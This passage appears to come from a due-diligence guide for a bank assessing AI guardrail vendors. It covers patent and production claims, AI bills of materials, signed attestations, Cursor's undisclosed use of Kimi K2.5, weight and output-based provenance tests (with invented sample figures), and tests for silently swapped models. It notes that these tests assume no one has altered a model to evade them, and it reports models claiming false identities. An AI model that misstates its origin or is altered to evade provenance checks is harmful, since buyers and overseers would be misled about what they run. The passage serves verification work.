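The Integrity Protocol's site says the system has been "running autonomously in production since February 2026". "In production" could mean that the system processes live data, that somebody relies on its output, or that a paying customer uses it. The site reports more than 145 autonomous runs and says the current deployment monitors "a financial thesis", but it names no customer. If the founder runs the system for his own purposes, the claim could be true and the bank could still be the first outside user.

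An archived copy of the site would show that the claim existed by a certain date, but not that the software was running. The registration date of the web address wouldn't help either, because the site uses a hosting company's shared domain. Code history is better evidence, although developers can set the dates on their own changes. The bank should prefer dates that somebody else recorded, such as a model provider's bills.

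One log entry on the site includes a Brent crude price of $94.81 and a ceasefire due to expire within 48 hours. If the bank can identify that day from market records and the news, it will know that the entry was written no earlier. That would date one run, but not the start of production.

### Patents

The same site carries the labels "Patent Pending" and "3 Patents Filed". The second is imprecise, because inventors file applications and a patent office may later grant patents. Both labels would be true if the founder had filed three US provisional applications, which the patent office does not examine and which lapse after 12 months unless a full application follows.

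A patent search can't disprove the claim yet. Offices normally publish a full application 18 months after its earliest filing date, so one filed in February 2026 would stay unpublished until August 2027. The US office doesn't publish provisional applications on their own, and it can keep a full one secret until grant if the applicant isn't also filing abroad. The site also gives no application number or inventor's name to search for. The founder could settle this by sending the filing receipts, which give a number and a date. US law penalises anyone who falsely advertises a product as "patent pending" to deceive, which is a modest reason to believe him.

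The bank would learn little about a product's quality even from a granted patent, because examiners don't measure how many bad payments the product catches. A patent also doesn't protect the bank if a competing vendor claims that the product infringes that vendor's patent. The bank needs a contract term that makes the seller cover the cost of such a claim.

### Bills of materials and attestations

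According to its site, the Integrity Protocol's gate runs on "a different model" from the one it checks, but the site doesn't name either one. Two models with different names can come from the same base model, in which case they are more likely to make the same mistakes.

An AI bill of materials should show where a product comes from. It is a structured list of the models, data sets and software libraries in the product, with their versions and licences. If researchers find a flaw in a base model, the bank can search its lists for every product that contains it. But the vendor writes the list, and public records often can't fill its gaps. Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, has nearly three million model repositories. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) points out that the site's field for naming a model's parent is optional and unverified. It cites an earlier study in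 which more than 60% of the models had no documented parent.

An attestation is a signed statement, for example that a model file with a particular hash came from a named base model on a named date. The bank computes the hash of its own copy and checks the signature with the vendor's public key. If the hash matches and the signature is valid, someone with the vendor's private key signed that statement about that exact file, and neither has been altered since. The statement can still be false, because a signature is valid even if the vendor signs a bill of materials that omits the base model.

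The bank also needs to know enough about the signer to rely on a signature. Meridian Verity offers signed releases that customers can verify offline, but a valid signature would show only that a release came from whoever holds Meridian Verity's key. The company also says that an independent replay of its published decision is pending and "will confirm" the signed result, but the replay isn't evidence until somebody outside the company has run it.

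### Cursor's Composer 2

In March 2026 Cursor launched Composer 2, a coding model, without mentioning that it had built it on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that a user found out within hours by routing Cursor's traffic through a program on his own computer, where he saw a model identifier that began with "kimi-k2p5-rl". A Cursor executive confirmed the connection the same day, and co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission a mistake.

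The identifier was only a label that Cursor could have changed, but Cursor's own accounts settle which base model it used. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base and explains that Cursor chose it after comparing candidates on how well they predicted Cursor's own code, how much they knew about coding, how well they kept track of a program's state and how efficiently they ran. Cursor then trained Kimi further on code and simulated coding sessions. Rush thanks the Kimi team in *A technical report on Composer 2*, a post on Cursor's site. Cursor later stated openly that Composer 2.5 uses the same base.

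Composer 2 is built on Kimi, but VentureBeat reports an executive's estimate that the base accounts for only about a quarter of the computing power that went into the model. For a buyer, though, even a heavily modified model keeps its base's licence and country of origin, so a bank with a rule against Chinese models could have unknowingly broken that rule by using Composer 2.

Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, quotes a licence clause that Moonshot introduced with Kimi K2 in July 2025. It requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently. In *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user cited this clause and asked why Cursor had not complied. Moonshot said that Cursor had access through an authorised commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models.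 That answers the charge that Cursor took the model without permission, but it doesn't show whether the partnership waived the naming requirement. VentureBeat suggests that Cursor may not have met that requirement at first. A bank should therefore ask a guardrail vendor for any private agreement about the base model as well as the public licence.

### Comparing weights

If the vendor hands over the files, the bank can examine the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning (further training for a particular job) usually changes the weights only slightly, so they stay measurably close to those of the original model.

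A similarity score needs a baseline, as a dispute in July 2025 showed. An anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between the weight statistics of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued about the number for days, until somebody compared it with the 0.3 to 0.7 typical of unrelated models. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's.

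Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reports such a baseline next to every score. It samples 100 to 300 megabytes of a model whose full download is about 15 gigabytes. In a test of 15 published models against eight possible parents, it found all 13 true relationships and made no false match among the other 107 pairs. By the rule of three, the 107 pairs support a false match rate under about 3%, if they are independent. The 13 true pairs support only a miss rate under about 21%. The tool can't detect distillation, in which developers train a new model on another model's outputs, because no weights pass from one to the other.

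### A provenance test, step by step

Vendors that host their product usually keep the weights to themselves, so the bank has to compare outputs. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, describe a test for this. Suppose the bank suspects that its guardrail's model judge and its payment agent run on the same base model:

1. The bank picks several control models, which do similar work to the suspected base but have no connection with the judge.
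2. It draws 1,000 short, random openings of text that different models would continue differently. "To be or not to" is useless, because almost any model would add "be".
3. It sends every opening to the judge, the suspected base and the controls, and records the first token (a word or part of a word) that each returns.
4. For each model, it calculates the share of openings on which that model and the judge return the same token.
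5. It uses a statistical test, the z-test, to check whether the suspected base agrees with the judge more often than every control does.

These invented results show how the last step works:

| Model | Agreement with the judge | Gap to the suspected base | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected base | 42% | – | – |
| Control A | 28% | 14 points | below 0.0001 |
| Control B | 31% | 11 points | below 0.0001 |
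| Control C | 36% | 6 points | 0.003 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least that large if the two models really agreed with the judge equally often. To keep the overall risk of a chance finding at 5%, the test compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the largest with 0.05. All three are small enough, so the test indicates a relationship.

If Control C had agreed on 39% of openings, its p-value would have been about 0.09 and the test would have found nothing. With 3,000 openings and the same percentages, the p-value would fall to about 0.01 and the test would report a relationship after all. More openings therefore help to find real relationships, but they also turn small, coincidental similarities into findings. The researchers' results on published models follow this pattern:

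| Openings | Precision, models of 1–4 billion parameters | Recall | Precision, models under 1 billion | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

In these runs, the test had to pick the parent from a list. When the researchers named one suspected parent in advance, as the bank would, precision was close to 100% and recall was similar. But all the models were small by current standards, and commercial judges may run on much larger ones.

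The 5% limit covers only errors due to chance in the choice of openings. Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge that they can't calculate a limit for errors from badly chosen controls. When they used only four controls, picked at random, precision dropped to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones. For a guard model, the controls should include other guard models. If the bank used only general chatbots, two guards that different companies built separately could look related simply because they do the same job. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) makes the broader criticism that most methods in this field rely on rules of thumb without rigorous statistical guarantees.

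### Products that hide their model

A commercial guardrail gives its model instructions that the customer can't see, which can ruin the comparison. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) retested Nikolić and colleagues' method on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The method scored 0.988 when every model received plain text, but only 0.461 when the source models received plain text and many of the suspect models received chat-formatted prompts.

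Zhang and colleagues' own method uses multiple-choice questions. For each source model, it selects 40 questions to which the model consistently gives a wrong answer that an unrelated model usually doesn't give. Derived models tend to inherit these mistakes. In one example, a model derived from Qwen-2.5-7B gave the same answer as its parent on 39 of 40 questions, while an unrelated model did so on 10. Across 770 pairs of models, the method found 87.8% of the related pairs at a false positive rate of 1%.

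That rate is low enough for testing one suspected base model, but not for searching through many. If the bank compared its judge with 50 possible bases and one was the true parent, the chance of at least one false match among the other 49 would be about 39%, assuming independent errors. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their scores as the sole basis for attributing a model or enforcing a licence.

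Neither method works on a product that returns only "allow" or "block". *AgentProv* (2026) does not need text because it compares how often agents choose each available tool, but it would have little to measure in a guardrail with only two verdicts. The bank would have to ask the vendor for a test connection to the underlying model and trust that the product uses the same model. Nikolić's and Zhang's teams also assume that nobody has altered the model to evade their tests.

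A related test can reveal whether a vendor has changed the model since the bank approved it. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two sets of sampled answers to the same prompts to test whether both could have come from the same model. With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time, at a false alarm rate of 5%. They then checked 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 differed from the version Meta had released, compared with the one or two expected from false alarms alone.

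A difference doesn't prove that the vendor swapped the model. Gao and colleagues' test also reacts to fine-tuning, compression and hidden watermarks. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that different serving software can produce a difference even with the same model. For a smaller model that had been compressed, the test's detection rate was usually only slightly above its 5% false alarm rate. A bank whose test finds a difference should ask the vendor what it changed and rerun its acceptance test.

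### Asking the model who built it

Asking the product which company made its model is easy, but the answer is weak evidence. A language model has no access to the records of its own development. It answers from patterns in its training text and from its instructions, and the vendor can write any name into the instructions.

Models have given wrong answers about their origins for years. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) records a model called Spark that identified itself as ChatGPT. The developers of such a model may have used the other company's model or its outputs, but the model may also have hallucinated the name or learned it from the many ChatGPT conversations on the web.

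*STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026), which is unrelated to Zhang's study despite its name, tested 16 models with questions hidden in stories, puzzles and pictures. MiniMax-M2.5 directly claimed a wrong identity in 82% of conversations, while GPT-5.4-Nano and Grok-4.1-fast almost never did. The researchers designed the questions to cause confusion, and they expect models to do adequately when asked directly. The high rates therefore show how easily a model's answer changes, not how often an ordinary customer would get a wrong one.

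Kimi K2.5, the base of Composer 2, gave a wrong identity in 61% of these conversations, and its successor, K2.6, did so in 11%. Krishna and Jain think that developers may have trained newer models more firmly on their identity. If so, a correct answer is also weak evidence, because it reflects what the developer trained the model to answer. A product built on K2.5 might name Moonshot, or the product's vendor, or an unrelated company. An unexpected name gives the bank good reason to ask the vendor for its bill of materials, but no grounds yet for an accusation.
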